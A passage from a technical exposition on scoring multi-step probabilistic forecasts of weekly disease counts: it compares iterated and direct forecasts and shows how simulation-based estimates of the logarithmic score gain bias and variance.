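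If dependence on the past fades as the horizon grows, $I_h$ goes to zero and the best attainable score levels off at the baseline's score. Catt (2026) cautions in *On the Limits of Prediction* that the dependence has to fade fast enough for this to happen. If each district's infection rate were drawn at random once and never changed, past counts would reveal the rate, and the best forecast would keep its lead over the baseline at every horizon.

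For a *Markov* process, in which only the current state matters for the future, DelSole and Tippett prove the stronger result that the divergence between the correct forecast and the baseline can't grow with the horizon even for a single starting point. Both distributions pass through the same transition probabilities each week, which can't move them further apart. The endemic-epidemic model with one lag is a Markov process.

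A model that uses only the latest counts can increase its lead over the baseline as the horizon grows, but the best possible forecast can't. In Catt's apparent counterexample, a monthly series strongly resembles its own values of a year earlier. A forecaster who sees only the latest value leads the baseline by 0.14 nats at one month, almost nothing at six months and about half a nat at twelve. At six months, she can't use the most useful observation, which comes from six months before the forecast and exactly a year before the target. With the full history, the lead in the same process is 0.65 nats at one month and 0.51 at both six and twelve.

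A lead over a wrong baseline can also grow with the horizon. DelSole and Tippett give the example of a process with an accelerating trend, where a baseline fixed at the start becomes more and more outdated. For a normal distribution, a baseline whose mean is off by one standard deviation loses half a nat at every horizon. If a disease model is still well ahead of a seasonal baseline many weeks out, the reason may be that the baseline is poor.

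### Why forecasters change places

For two forecasters A and B, the entropy cancels and the expected gap at horizon $h$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{logS}(A_h)]-\mathbb{E}[\text{logS}(B_h)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(g_h\|A_h)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(g_h\|B_h)\big].$$

This difference can change sign from one horizon to another. Only a forecaster who issues $g_h$ can be sure that nobody with the same information will beat her in expectation at any horizon, because her divergence is always zero. A worse forecaster can still score better over a few weeks by luck, and a crude model that also uses hospital admissions may beat the true distribution given case counts alone.

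A normal approximation to large counts makes the reversal easy to calculate. Suppose that a district's weekly count has *persistence* $\phi=0.8$. If it is 100 above its long-run mean this week, its expected value is 80 above the mean next week and 64 above it the week after. Let $Y_t$ be the count's distance from its mean in standard deviations. Changing the unit in this way adds the same constant to everyone's score, so the gaps between forecasters stay the same. Then

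$$Y_{t+1}=\phi Y_t+\text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance $1-\phi^2$, which keeps the variance of $Y$ at 1. Chaining $h$ of these steps gives $Y_{t+h}$ a mean of $\phi^hY_t$ and a variance of $1-\phi^{2h}$.

A normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ has the score $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v)+(y-\mu)^2/(2v)$. The baseline always forecasts mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected score is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)+\tfrac12$. Now take a forecaster who knows the long-run mean and variance but assumes persistence $b$. Write $a=b^h$ for the correlation she assumes at horizon $h$ and $r=\phi^h$ for the true one. She forecasts mean $aY_t$ and variance $1-a^2$, and her expected squared error is $1-2ar+a^2$. Her expected lead over the baseline is therefore

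$$L_h=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\ln(1-a^2)-\frac{1-2ar+a^2}{2(1-a^2)}=-\tfrac12\ln(1-a^2)-\frac{a(a-r)}{1-a^2}.$$

The first term of the last expression is the lead she would have if her persistence were right. The correct model has $a=r$, so the second term is zero and the lead is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\phi^{2h})$. DelSole and Tippett derive the same formula for the mutual information.

| Horizon (weeks) | Correct model's lead over baseline | Lead if assumed persistence is 0.9 | Divergence of the 0.9 forecast from the truth |
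|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.357 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.263 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.152 | 0.041 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.092 | −0.0025 | 0.094 |
| 8 | 0.014 | −0.036 | 0.051 |

The forecaster who assumes 0.9 gets 70% of the available lead at one week, about half at two weeks and just over a quarter at three. She is slightly behind the baseline at four weeks and clearly behind at eight. Between one and eight weeks, her forecasts' divergence from the truth falls by two thirds, but the baseline's divergence, which equals the correct model's lead, falls by 97%.

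By eight weeks, the correct model's forecasts differ little from the baseline's. Catt uses Pinsker's inequality to turn mutual information into a limit on this difference. On average, the probabilities that the two assign to any event can differ by at most 8.5 percentage points.

An estimate of 0.9 is a plausible error, because with 52 weeks of data the standard error of the estimated persistence is about $\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)/52}=0.083$. A forecaster who underestimates persistence never falls behind the baseline in this example, because $a<r$ makes both terms of $L_h$ positive. A forecaster who assumes a persistence of 0.4 trails the 0.9 forecaster at one, two and three weeks but leads from four weeks onward.

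The ranking also depends on the state of the outbreak when the forecast is made. If the current count is at its long-run mean, the 0.9 forecaster expects to score 0.033 nats below the baseline at four weeks. If the count is two standard deviations above the mean, she expects to score 0.089 nats above it. In that case she forecasts 1.31 standard deviations above the mean when the true expectation is 0.82, but the baseline forecasts the mean itself, which is further off. By eight weeks the true expectation has dropped to 0.34 and she still forecasts 0.86, so she expects to score 0.121 nats below the baseline. A four-week comparison could therefore favor either one, depending on how many outbreaks the test period contains.

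The 0.9 forecaster's deficit peaks at 0.037 nats at seven weeks and shrinks to 0.006 by week 20, because she has the long-run mean and variance right. Now suppose a model has the wrong long-run distribution. If the effect of the starting point on its forecasts dies out, they settle at the model's own long-run distribution $f_\infty$, and its deficit against a correct baseline tends to $\mathrm{KL}(g_\infty\|f_\infty)$, where $g_\infty$ is the true long-run distribution. This limit is positive, so the model eventually scores worse than the baseline, however good it is one week ahead. In practice, forecasters estimate the baseline from a few seasons, so it is wrong too, and scores far ahead compare two imperfect long-run distributions.

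A forecast that scores worse than the baseline can still contain information. *Predictability and Information Theory. Part II* measures imperfect forecasts by their mutual information with the outcomes, which manipulating the forecast cannot increase. The 0.9 forecaster's mean is a fixed multiple of the latest count, so her forecasts contain as much information as the correct ones, 0.014 nats at eight weeks. A user who learned from past errors how far to shrink her forecasts towards the mean, and how wide to make them, could recover the correct forecasts' full lead over the baseline.

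### Iterated and direct forecasts

*Iterated* forecasts, such as those from the endemic-epidemic model, apply a one-step model repeatedly. *Direct* forecasts use a separate model for each horizon. Bracher and Held suggest this difference as a possible reason why a method with separate models overtook theirs in forecasting dengue at horizons of four weeks or more.

If the one-step model is right, iterating it makes better use of the data. In the persistence example, the iterated forecaster estimates $\phi$ and raises it to the power $h$, while the direct forecaster estimates the slope of $Y_{t+h}$ on $Y_t$. Both estimates approach $0.8^h$ with enough data. With $n$ weeks of data, standard large-sample formulas give the iterated slope a variance of about $1.5/n$ at four weeks, compared with $2.4/n$ for the direct slope. At eight weeks, the variances are about $1.0/n$ and $4.0/n$. With a year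 of data, the direct slope at eight weeks has a standard error of 0.28, which is larger than the slope itself, 0.17.

*Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected squared error of a forecast into irreducible noise, bias from the form of the model, and variance from estimation. For iterated forecasts, the estimation variance is roughly the one-step variance times an amplification factor. In the persistence example, this factor is $h^2\phi^{2h-2}$, the squared derivative of $\phi^h$. It rises to 4.2 at four and five weeks and falls to 2.8 at eight.

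If the one-step model is wrong, iterating it compounds the error. Suppose infections have persistence 0.8, but random variation in reporting makes up a quarter of the variance of the reported counts. Reported counts $h$ weeks apart then have correlation $0.75\times0.8^h$, which is 0.6 at one week and 0.31 at four. A one-lag model fitted to one-week changes has persistence 0.6, so iterating it gives a four-week correlation of $0.6^4=0.13$. A direct four-week forecast from the latest count uses the correct value of 0.31.

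| Horizon (weeks) | Lead over baseline, iterated | Lead over baseline, direct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The iterated forecaster can fix this by adding lags, as Bracher and Held do, since older counts help to separate infections from reporting noise.

Green and colleagues prove that with two lags and a horizon of two, for any direct linear model, some linear one-step model reproduces it when iterated. They conclude that iterating adds no bias in the linear case. But fitting to one-step errors may not produce that one-step model. In the reporting example, a persistence of 0.74 would give the right slope at four weeks, but one-step fitting gives 0.6.

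In the largest comparison among these sources, *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) tested direct and iterated forecasts on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. Iterated forecasts usually had smaller errors, especially when the models could use many lags, and their relative performance improved with the horizon. In *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann use theory and simulation and also find that iteration is more accurate in small samples and at long horizons, where estimation error matters most, but that direct forecasts may be more accurate when the model's dynamics are wrong. They also find that adding information from other series helps mostly at short horizons.

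Nonlinear models can behave differently. Green and colleagues trained very small neural networks to forecast two steps ahead on a standard test series, using 50 random seeds. The iterated networks had lower average error but varied more from run to run, contrary to the usual belief that iteration increases bias and reduces variance. *Forecasting (2020)*, a broad review of the field, describes a compromise that makes iterated forecasts first and then fits a direct model to their errors.

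Most of this evidence concerns point forecasts of economic series, judged by squared error, so it is only a rough guide to joint count forecasts. For count vectors, iteration has a further advantage: at horizons of two weeks or more, chaining the one-step model produces the dependence between districts automatically, whereas a direct forecaster has to model it separately at each horizon.

### Why plug-in forecasts are too narrow far ahead

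If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the full variance of a future count has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_{t+h})=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y_{t+h}\mid\theta)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y_{t+h}\mid\theta]\big).$$

A plug-in forecast treats the estimated parameters as exact, so it leaves out the last term, which reflects how much the forecast mean would change if the parameters were different. One week ahead, this term is usually small because the latest counts largely determine the mean. At long horizons, the mean depends on the model's long-run level, which can be very sensitive to the parameters.

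An endemic-epidemic model of a single district with endemic component $\nu=1$ and epidemic factor $\phi$ has a long-run mean of $\nu/(1-\phi)$. Suppose there are 5 cases this week, and $\phi$ is equally likely to be 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

| | $\phi=0.7$ | $\phi=0.8$ | $\phi=0.9$ | Variance left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean one week ahead | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.17 |
| Mean four weeks ahead | 3.7 | 5 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
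| Long-run mean | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | 8.0 |

The example exaggerates the problem by holding $\nu$ fixed. In a fitted model, a high estimate of $\phi$ tends to come with a low estimate of $\nu$, because together they have to match the average count. This offsets part of the spread.

The logarithmic score penalises forecasts that are too narrow more than forecasts that are too wide. If a normal forecast has the right mean but the true variance is $k$ times the forecast variance, the expected extra score is $\tfrac12(k-1-\ln k)$. This is 0.153 nats when the forecast variance is half the true variance, and 0.097 nats when it is double. If the forecasts for twelve independent districts all have half the true variance, the expected joint score rises by 1.8 nats.

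Bracher and Held found that their dengue forecasts were well calibrated one week ahead. Four weeks ahead, too many observations fell near the upper end of the forecast distribution. Overly narrow distributions would help to explain this, but they should produce too many observations at both ends, so the forecasts were probably also too low. Including parameter uncertainty in the forecasts would have required a Bayesian model with carefully chosen prior distributions, fitted by simulation.

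### Scoring a whole path

A forecaster can also give a joint distribution for all the count vectors from week $t+1$ to week $t+H$, called a path. By the chain rule of probability, the path's score is

$$-\ln f(\mathbf{y}_{t+1},\dots,\mathbf{y}_{t+H})=\sum_{k=1}^{H}-\ln f(\mathbf{y}_{t+k}\mid\mathbf{y}_{t+1},\dots,\mathbf{y}_{t+k-1}),$$

where every term also conditions on the data up to week $t$. Each term is a *one-step* score, for a forecast that already knows the preceding weeks of the path. However long the path is, its score never asks how well the model forecasts week $t+8$ from week $t$ alone.

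In the persistence example, the 0.9 forecaster leads the baseline by 0.357 nats at each step. Over an eight-week path, her expected lead is 2.85 nats if the baseline treats the weeks as independent. When only the count eight weeks ahead is scored, she trails the same baseline by 0.036 nats. Both rankings are correct, because she describes how each week's count depends on the previous week's better than the baseline does, but is worse at forecasting the count eight weeks ahead.

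The correct model leads by 4.09 nats over the eight-week path. Of this, 0.511 nats come from knowing this week's count, and the other 3.58 come from knowing how the future weeks depend on one another. *Predictability, complexity and learning* measures how much information the past gives about a whole stretch of the future, taken together. In a Markov process, this equals the information the past gives about the next week alone, however long the path is.

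Adding up one-step scores is central to the statistician Philip Dawid's *prequential* (predictive sequential) approach. *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks (2013)* uses the chain rule to show that choosing the model with the lowest total score is the same as choosing the one that gave the whole data set the highest probability. This remains true if the forecaster refits her model every week, but the probability then belongs to her whole forecasting procedure rather than to one fixed model.

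The probabilities from successive four-week-ahead forecasts don't multiply to the probability of the data, because each forecast ignores three weeks of data that the chain rule would use. The Bayesian argument for the logarithmic score is that score differences add up to the change in the log odds between two models. This argument therefore applies to totals of one-week-ahead scores but not to totals at longer horizons. Summing over horizons doesn't solve this problem, because rolling forecasts for one to eight weeks ahead predict each week's counts eight times, while the prequential approach, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes, predicts each outcome exactly once. The overlapping forecasts also tend to have related errors, which complicates tests across horizons.

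Dawid's *prequential principle* applies at any horizon. In the version in *Verification of internal risk measure estimates (2014)*, an evaluation should use only the data and the forecasts actually issued, not the algorithm that produced them. An evaluator can then compare iterated and direct forecasts without knowing which is which, and a model's theoretical correctness doesn't count in its favor. Dawid called it "a rather vague principle" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid (2023)*, and it doesn't specify whether to score paths or single horizons.

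That choice depends on how the forecast will be used. A hospital planning its beds for eight weeks from now should compare forecasters at that horizon. A researcher asking which model better describes transmission from week to week should use one-step or path scores. An agency concerned with total cases over the next two months needs a joint distribution for the path, because the uncertainty of the total depends on how the weekly counts depend on one another. Direct forecasts don't provide a joint distribution unless the forecaster adds a model of the dependence between horizons.

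## Estimating the score by simulation

The exact probability of a count vector two or more weeks ahead is a sum of too many terms to compute, so forecasters simulate some of the possibilities for the weeks in between and average over them. The resulting estimate of the logarithmic score has a random error and a bias. Both tend to grow with the number of districts and the horizon, and with too few simulations they can change which of two forecasters ranks higher.

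### The algorithm

To score a forecast for week $t+h$, Bracher and Held fit the model to the data up to week $t$ and then take three steps:

1. Simulate $K$ paths from the model, each consisting of count vectors for weeks $t+1$ to $t+h-1$.
2. For each path $k$, compute the means that the path implies for week $t+h$, and then the exact probability of the observed vector given those means. This is a product of $m$ negative binomial probabilities, $q_k=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(Y_{i,t+h}=y_{i,t+h}\mid\text{path }k)$.
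3. Average these probabilities over the paths and take minus the logarithm:

$$\hat p=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k,\qquad \widehat{\text{logS}}=-\ln\hat p .$$

The simulation stops one week before the target. Given a simulated path, the last step is an ordinary one-week-ahead forecast, which has a formula. The average $\hat p$ is called the *Rao-Blackwellised estimator*, after a theorem about reducing the variance of an estimate by replacing a random quantity with its conditional expectation.

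In the earlier example with districts A and B, the means for next week are 4 and 2. Suppose the forecaster simulates three paths to estimate the probability that A will have 1 case and B will have none two weeks from now.

| Simulated counts next week (A, B) | Means two weeks ahead | Probability of 1 and 0 | Minus log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 3.0, 2.2 | 0.0435 | 3.13 |
| 6, 2 | 5.0, 3.4 | 0.0160 | 4.14 |
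| 0, 1 | 1.2, 1.6 | 0.0904 | 2.40 |

The average probability is 0.0500, which gives a score of 3.00. Averaging the last column instead, an easy mistake to make in code, would give 3.22. The average of the scores is always at least as high as the score of the average probability, and more simulation doesn't remove the difference.

Bracher and Held also evaluate each district's probabilities over a range of counts, because they want prediction intervals for the separate districts. Scoring requires only the probabilities at the observed counts. With twelve districts and $K=1000$, the value they use throughout, each forecast requires 12,000 negative binomial probabilities. Forecasts for 156 weeks at horizons of two, three and four weeks require about 5.6 million, which a laptop can easily compute. The same set of three-week paths can be used for all three horizons, since a two-week forecast needs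 only the first week of each path.

If the model uses several lags, the means for week $t+h$ depend partly on simulated weeks and partly on observed ones. With five lags and a horizon of two weeks, only the most recent week is simulated, so the probabilities $q_k$ vary less from path to path.

### Working with logarithms

A computer's standard floating-point numbers cannot represent a positive number below about $5\times10^{-324}$, which corresponds to a score of 744. Smaller probabilities become zero, which makes the score infinite even though the forecast gave the outcome a positive probability. The joint score for twelve districts is far below 744, but the score for finer data can exceed it. Moran, Trangucci and Madsen (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Mixing and Transmission Heterogeneity in Stratified Disease Surveillance Models*, fit a model to COVID-19 cases in 66 areas of Michigan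 and six age groups, or 396 counts a week. At 2 nats per count, the joint score for one week would be 792, which is above the limit.

The remedy is to add up the logarithms of the $m$ probabilities, which gives $\ell_k=\ln q_k$ for each path, and to subtract the largest of these, $M$, before leaving the logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\hat p=M+\ln\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\ell_k-M}\right).$$

This is the *log-sum-exp* formula. The largest term in the sum is now 1, so the sum can't round to zero. If three paths have log-probabilities of −800, −801 and −805, the terms are 1, 0.368 and 0.007, their average is 0.458, and the score is $800+0.78=800.78$. Terms for paths with much lower log-probabilities may still round to zero, but they would have added almost nothing to the average.

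### Bias and standard error

The average $\hat p$ is an unbiased estimate of the true probability $p$, but its logarithm is biased. Write $\hat p=p(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the relative error, with mean zero. Let

$$v=\frac{\text{Var}(q_k)}{p^2}$$

be the *relative variance* of a single draw. With $K$ independent paths, $\varepsilon$ has variance $v/K$. A Taylor expansion of the logarithm gives

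$$-\ln\hat p=-\ln p-\varepsilon+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2-\dots$$

Taking expectations removes the term in $\varepsilon$ and leaves half its variance, so

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{v}{2K},\qquad\text{standard error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{v}{K}} .$$

By Jensen's inequality, the estimated score is too high on average for any $K$, even where the expansion is inaccurate, so the forecast looks worse than it is. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, use the same two formulas for Bayesian forecasts, with the opposite sign because they don't put a minus in front of the logarithm.

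The bias is half the square of the standard error, so it is 0.00125 nats when the standard error is 0.05 and 0.125 nats when the standard error is 0.5. Averaging over many weeks shrinks the random error but not the bias. Over 156 weeks, random errors of 0.5 nats shrink to 0.04 in the average score, about a third of the bias.

### Counting matches

A simpler method is to simulate the target week as well and compute the share of the $K$ simulated vectors that equal the observed one. This is the *counting estimator*. It requires no formula for the last step, so it works with any model that can produce simulated counts. But if no simulated vector matches, the estimated probability is zero and the score is infinite. Held and Meyer point out that this problem occurs even for single counts.

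The two districts that share an unknown rate, with 8 cases in each, make a convenient test because we know the exact probability, $p=0.00389$, which gives a score of 5.55. Each simulated vector matches with probability $p$, so the relative variance per draw is $p(1-p)/p^2=(1-p)/p=256$. With $K=1000$ draws, the standard error of the estimated score is $\sqrt{0.256}=0.51$. The expected number of matches is only 3.9. The estimated score is 6.91 with one match, 6.21 with two and 4.83 with eight. There is a 2% chance, $(1-p)^{1000}$, of no match at all, which gives an infinite score. The expected score is therefore infinite, although the Taylor formula gives a finite value.

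For the Rao-Blackwellised estimator, the forecaster draws only the rate, and the exact probability given a rate $\lambda$ is a product of Poisson probabilities. Let $p_m$ be the probability that $m$ districts sharing one rate all have 8 cases. Averaging over the exponential distribution of the rate gives

$$p_m=\int_0^\infty\frac{e^{-\lambda/5}}{5}\left(\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^8}{8!}\right)^{m}d\lambda=\frac{(8m)!}{5\,(8!)^m\,(m+\frac15)^{8m+1}} .$$

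Squaring a product of $m$ equal factors gives a product of $2m$ such factors, so the average of $q^2$ is $p_{2m}$. The relative variance per draw is therefore

$$v=\frac{p_{2m}}{p_m^2}-1 .$$

For two districts, $p_4=5.39\times10^{-5}$ and $v=2.57$. With 1000 draws the standard error is 0.051 and the bias is 0.0013. The counting estimator would need about 100 times as many draws to be as precise.

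When the draws are independent, the variance of the Rao-Blackwellised estimator is no larger than that of counting. Each draw contributes a term with mean $p$ to either estimator, so the estimator whose terms have the smaller mean square has the smaller variance. In counting, each term is 0 or 1, and its mean square is $p$. In the Rao-Blackwellised estimator, each term is a probability $q\le1$, so the mean of $q^2$ is at most the mean of $q$, which is $p$.

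### Twelve districts

If twelve districts share the rate and all have 8 cases, the probability is $p_{12}=4.5\times10^{-12}$, which gives a score of 26.1. A forecaster who counts simulated vectors that match the observed one would need about 220 billion simulations on average to see a match. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator has $v=p_{24}/p_{12}^2-1=7.6$, so 1000 draws still give a standard error of 0.087 and a bias of 0.004.

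The relative variance grows this slowly because all twelve counts depend on one unknown rate. Eight cases in every district are likely only if that rate is near 8. As the number of districts $m$ grows, the range of rates that fit all the counts shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, and the share of useful draws shrinks with it.

Now suppose each district has its own independent rate, from the same exponential distribution. The forecaster draws twelve rates at a time, multiplies the twelve Poisson probabilities and averages the products. For independent factors, the average of the squared product is the product of the average squares, so

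$$1+v=\left(\frac{p_2}{p_1^2}\right)^{12}=2.586^{12}\approx 89{,}000 .$$

A draw is useful only if all twelve of its rates suit their counts. The forecaster would need about 36 million draws to reduce the standard error to 0.05. For the 72 counts a week in the Berlin norovirus data, the same calculation gives a relative variance of about $5\times10^{29}$.

| Counts of 8 | Exact probability | $v$, counting | $v$, Rao-Blackwellised |
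|---|---|---|---|
| Two districts, shared rate | $3.9\times10^{-3}$ | 256 | 2.6 |
| Twelve districts, shared rate | $4.5\times10^{-12}$ | $2.2\times10^{11}$ | 7.6 |
| Twelve districts, independent rates | $1.2\times10^{-17}$ | $8.7\times10^{16}$ | 89,000 |

When the rates are independent, the joint probability is the product of the district probabilities, so the forecaster can average within each district first and then multiply the twelve averages. The same 1000 draws then give a standard error of 0.14 and a bias of 0.01. The endemic-epidemic model doesn't allow this at longer horizons, because each district's mean depends on the simulated counts in other districts. Averaging district by district would ignore the dependence that the joint score is meant to measure.

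### What to expect from an endemic-epidemic model

The endemic-epidemic model falls between the shared rate and the independent rates. The simulation draws a separate count for each district every week, but an outbreak in one district also raises the means in its neighbours. In the example with A and B, the two means have a correlation of 0.65 at a two-week horizon and 0.81 in the long run.

A formula from Gustafsson and Villani gives an idea of the size of the problem. They derive it for normal forecasts whose mean is uncertain because of estimation, and the same algebra applies if the mean varies from path to path. Let $c$ be the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the counts around it, and let $D^2$ be the squared distance between the observed vector and the centre of the forecast, summed over the $m$ districts, with each distance in standard deviations of the counts around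 their mean. Then

$$1+v=\left(1+\frac{c^2}{1+2c}\right)^{m/2}\exp\left(\frac{c\,D^2}{(1+c)(1+2c)}\right).$$

The exponential makes the relative variance very sensitive to surprising outcomes. The relative variance is also sensitive to the number of districts, because $D^2$ averages $m(1+c)$ if the forecast is right.

In district A of the example, simulated weeks account for a quarter of the forecast variance at a two-week horizon ($c=1/3$) and about half in the long run ($c=1$). If twelve districts had these values and their means varied independently, the formula would give these results.

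| Variance from simulated weeks | $v$ in an average week | Bias with $K=1000$ | $v$ in a one-in-fifty week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 15 | 0.008 | 178 |
| Half | 306 | 0.15 | 16,700 |

Here $D^2$ equals its expected value in an average week and twice that in a one-in-fifty week, which occurs at about that rate even if the forecasts are right. The figures are probably too pessimistic for the real model, since its means are correlated across districts and the negative binomial has heavier tails than the normal. Bracher and Held report that simulating the joint forecasts with 1000 paths gave very stable results for up to twelve districts and at most four weeks ahead, which is consistent with the less severe cases in the table.

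The bias affects the comparison between horizons because it tends to increase with $h$. The plug-in forecast has no bias at one week, where it has an exact formula, and a seasonal baseline with its own formula has none at any horizon. A bias of 0.15 nats for twelve districts is 0.013 per district, almost as large as the correct model's true lead of 0.014 over the baseline at eight weeks in the persistence example. Simulating too few paths could therefore make a good model appear to lose its lead at long horizons. With 100,000 paths, the same bias would be 0.0015 nats for the whole vector.

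### Parameter draws

A Bayesian forecaster has a *posterior distribution* for the model's parameters, which expresses her uncertainty about them after seeing the data. To include this uncertainty in the algorithm, she first draws a set of parameters from the posterior for each $k$, then uses them both to simulate a path and to compute $q_k$. The probability is then an average over draws even at a horizon of one week. Uncertainty about a parameter that applies to all districts, such as a common epidemic factor, behaves like the shared rate and adds relatively little variance, while separate uncertain parameters for each district add more.

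Forecasters usually obtain posterior draws by *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), in which each draw depends on the one before. The formulas for bias and standard error then hold approximately if $K$ is replaced by the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative.

Moran and colleagues use such draws to score Bayesian versions of the endemic-epidemic model on simulated data with the same dimensions as the Berlin norovirus data. They average products of 72 negative binomial probabilities, and each fit keeps 6,000 posterior draws. Their new model gives the infected people in every district and age group an unobserved total infectiousness, so each week has up to 72 extra random quantities, and the counts are dependent even one week ahead. Simulation error is likely to be larger for this model than for the standard one. The resulting bias would favor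 the standard model, so it can't explain cases where the new model scores better.

Surprising observations are the main danger for estimates from parameter draws. Gustafsson and Villani found that a single one had a large effect when they forecast US output growth, inflation and interest rates with a Bayesian model. They used the logarithmic score over 200 quarters, from 1970 to 2019, to choose how strongly to shrink the model's coefficients. Five runs with 5,000 draws each, differing only in their random numbers, gave values for this setting from 0.30 to 0.80. Much of the variation came from the third quarter of 1980, when interest rates moved in a way that was almost impossible under the model. Even with 20,000 draws, the estimated score for that quarter could differ between runs by 4 or 5 nats.

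Their alternative uses the chain rule, by which the total one-step score over a test period equals the log-probability of the full data set minus that of the training data. Methods such as bridge sampling can estimate both accurately. For a version of the model that allowed for heavier tails, the standard deviation of the total score across runs was 0.54 with the usual average over draws and 0.09 with bridge sampling. The five runs of the shrinkage exercise also agreed much better, selecting values of 0.50 or 0.55 when the scores came from another estimator of the same two log-probabilities. This approach suits totals of one-week-ahead scores but not totals at longer horizons.

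### Other ways to turn draws into a forecast

Krüger and colleagues compare several ways of estimating a forecast distribution from MCMC output. The *mixture-of-parameters* approximation, also known as the Rao-Blackwellised estimator, averages the exact conditional distributions over the parameter draws. They avoid the older name because the Rao-Blackwell theorem's guarantee of a smaller variance doesn't readily extend to dependent draws. The other methods use simulated outcomes instead of parameters. A forecaster can use their empirical distribution, fit a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, or smooth them with a *kernel density estimate*, which places a small bump on each simulated value and adds up the bumps.

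They call an approximation *consistent* for a score if its expected score approaches that of the exact forecast distribution as the number of draws grows. The expectation is over outcomes from the exact distribution, so the definition concerns only the quality of the approximation, not how well the model describes the world.

For the continuous ranked probability score, both the mixture-of-parameters approximation and the empirical distribution are consistent under very weak conditions, namely that the MCMC sampler converges to the right posterior distribution and the forecast distribution has a finite mean. For the logarithmic score, the proof for the mixture-of-parameters approximation also requires that the outcomes lie in a bounded interval, that the forecast density is continuous and positive throughout it, and that the conditional densities are continuous. Krüger and colleagues think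 weaker conditions would suffice, but this is the strongest result they could prove.

The logarithmic score needs stricter conditions because it depends on ratios of probabilities. If an approximation gives an outcome a probability of $10^{-9}$ when the true probability is $10^{-6}$, the error is tiny in the cumulative probabilities that the ranked probability score uses, but it changes the logarithmic score for that outcome by 6.9 nats. When a forecaster simulates counts from a negative binomial distribution, the counting estimator gives zero probability to every count above the largest one simulated. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact forecast is therefore infinite for every $K$, although its expected ranked probability score converges to the right value. An average of negative binomial distributions avoids this problem because it gives every count a positive probability.

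A kernel density estimate is consistent for the logarithmic score only under further conditions on the kernel, the width of the bumps and the dependence between draws, and these conditions are hard to check in practice. The normal approximation is consistent only if the forecast is normal. Using it with the logarithmic score ranks models as the *Dawid-Sebastiani score* does. That score depends only on the forecast's mean and variance, so it can't distinguish between two forecasts that share both, and it is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

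Krüger and colleagues tested the methods with finite numbers of draws by simulating MCMC output for which the exact forecast was known to be a Student t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. They repeated the experiment 1000 times. The mixture-of-parameters approximation was by far the best. Under the logarithmic score, its median divergence was lower with 50 draws than the kernel estimate's was with 20,000. Under the continuous ranked probability score, it needed 150 draws to do so. The kernel estimate's logarithmic score varied a great deal between repetitions even in large samples, and the normal approximation's error stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

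They found the same order in forecasts of US economic growth for 74 quarters from 1996 to 2014. They ran MCMC 16 times for each forecast, and the mixture-of-parameters scores varied least from run to run and tended to be the lowest.

These results are for single continuous quantities. Krüger and colleagues say that all the methods carry over to counts, with a Poisson or negative binomial as the conditional distribution. For vectors, they warn that kernel estimates deteriorate quickly as the dimension rises, and they expect the mixture-of-parameters approximation to have numerical difficulties in high dimensions. The relative variance of 89,000 in the example with twelve independent rates supports this expectation.

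### Correcting for the size of an ensemble

Some forecasters can supply only a limited number of simulated outcomes and have no formula for any step. Weather centres are an example, because each member of a weather ensemble is a run of a physical model that takes a lot of computing. A common solution is to fit a multivariate normal distribution to the members and score its density. The fitted means and covariances contain estimation error, which worsens the expected score.

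Leutbecher and Baran (2024), in *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*, calculate this cost exactly. They assume that the members are independent draws from a normal distribution and that the observation comes from the same distribution. For large $n$ the expected extra score is approximately

$$\frac{m(m+3)}{4n} .$$

A normal distribution in $m$ dimensions has $m$ means and $m(m+1)/2$ variances and covariances, for a total of $m(m+3)/2$ parameters. In the formula, each parameter adds $1/(2n)$ nats to the score. For twelve quantities and 1000 members, the extra score is about 0.05 nats. With 100 members, the approximation gives 0.45 nats and the exact formula gives 0.56.

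To remove the bias, Leutbecher and Baran multiply the term for the squared distance between the observation and the ensemble mean by $(n-m-2)/(n-1)$ and subtract a known constant that depends only on $n$ and $m$. The corrected score has the same expected value for any ensemble with more than $m+2$ members, even if the observation doesn't come from the ensemble's distribution.

They tested the correction on forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for autumn 2023, using between 8 and 100 members and vectors of 2 to 12 weather variables. Without the correction, the number of members could matter more than the horizon. For temperature at four points, a six-day forecast with 100 members scored better than a two-day forecast with 12. For twelve wind components two days ahead, a forecast with 16 members scored 68.8 nats worse than one with 100. The correction reduced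 this gap to 0.2 nats. It worked slightly less well at longer horizons, where the ensembles were generally further from a normal distribution.

The correction removes the effect of ensemble size but not the error from assuming a normal distribution. That assumption may be reasonable for large counts, provided the forecaster converts the density to probabilities of whole counts. It is not reasonable for districts with a few cases a week and many zeros, and the Rao-Blackwellised estimator is a better choice wherever the model has a formula for the last step.

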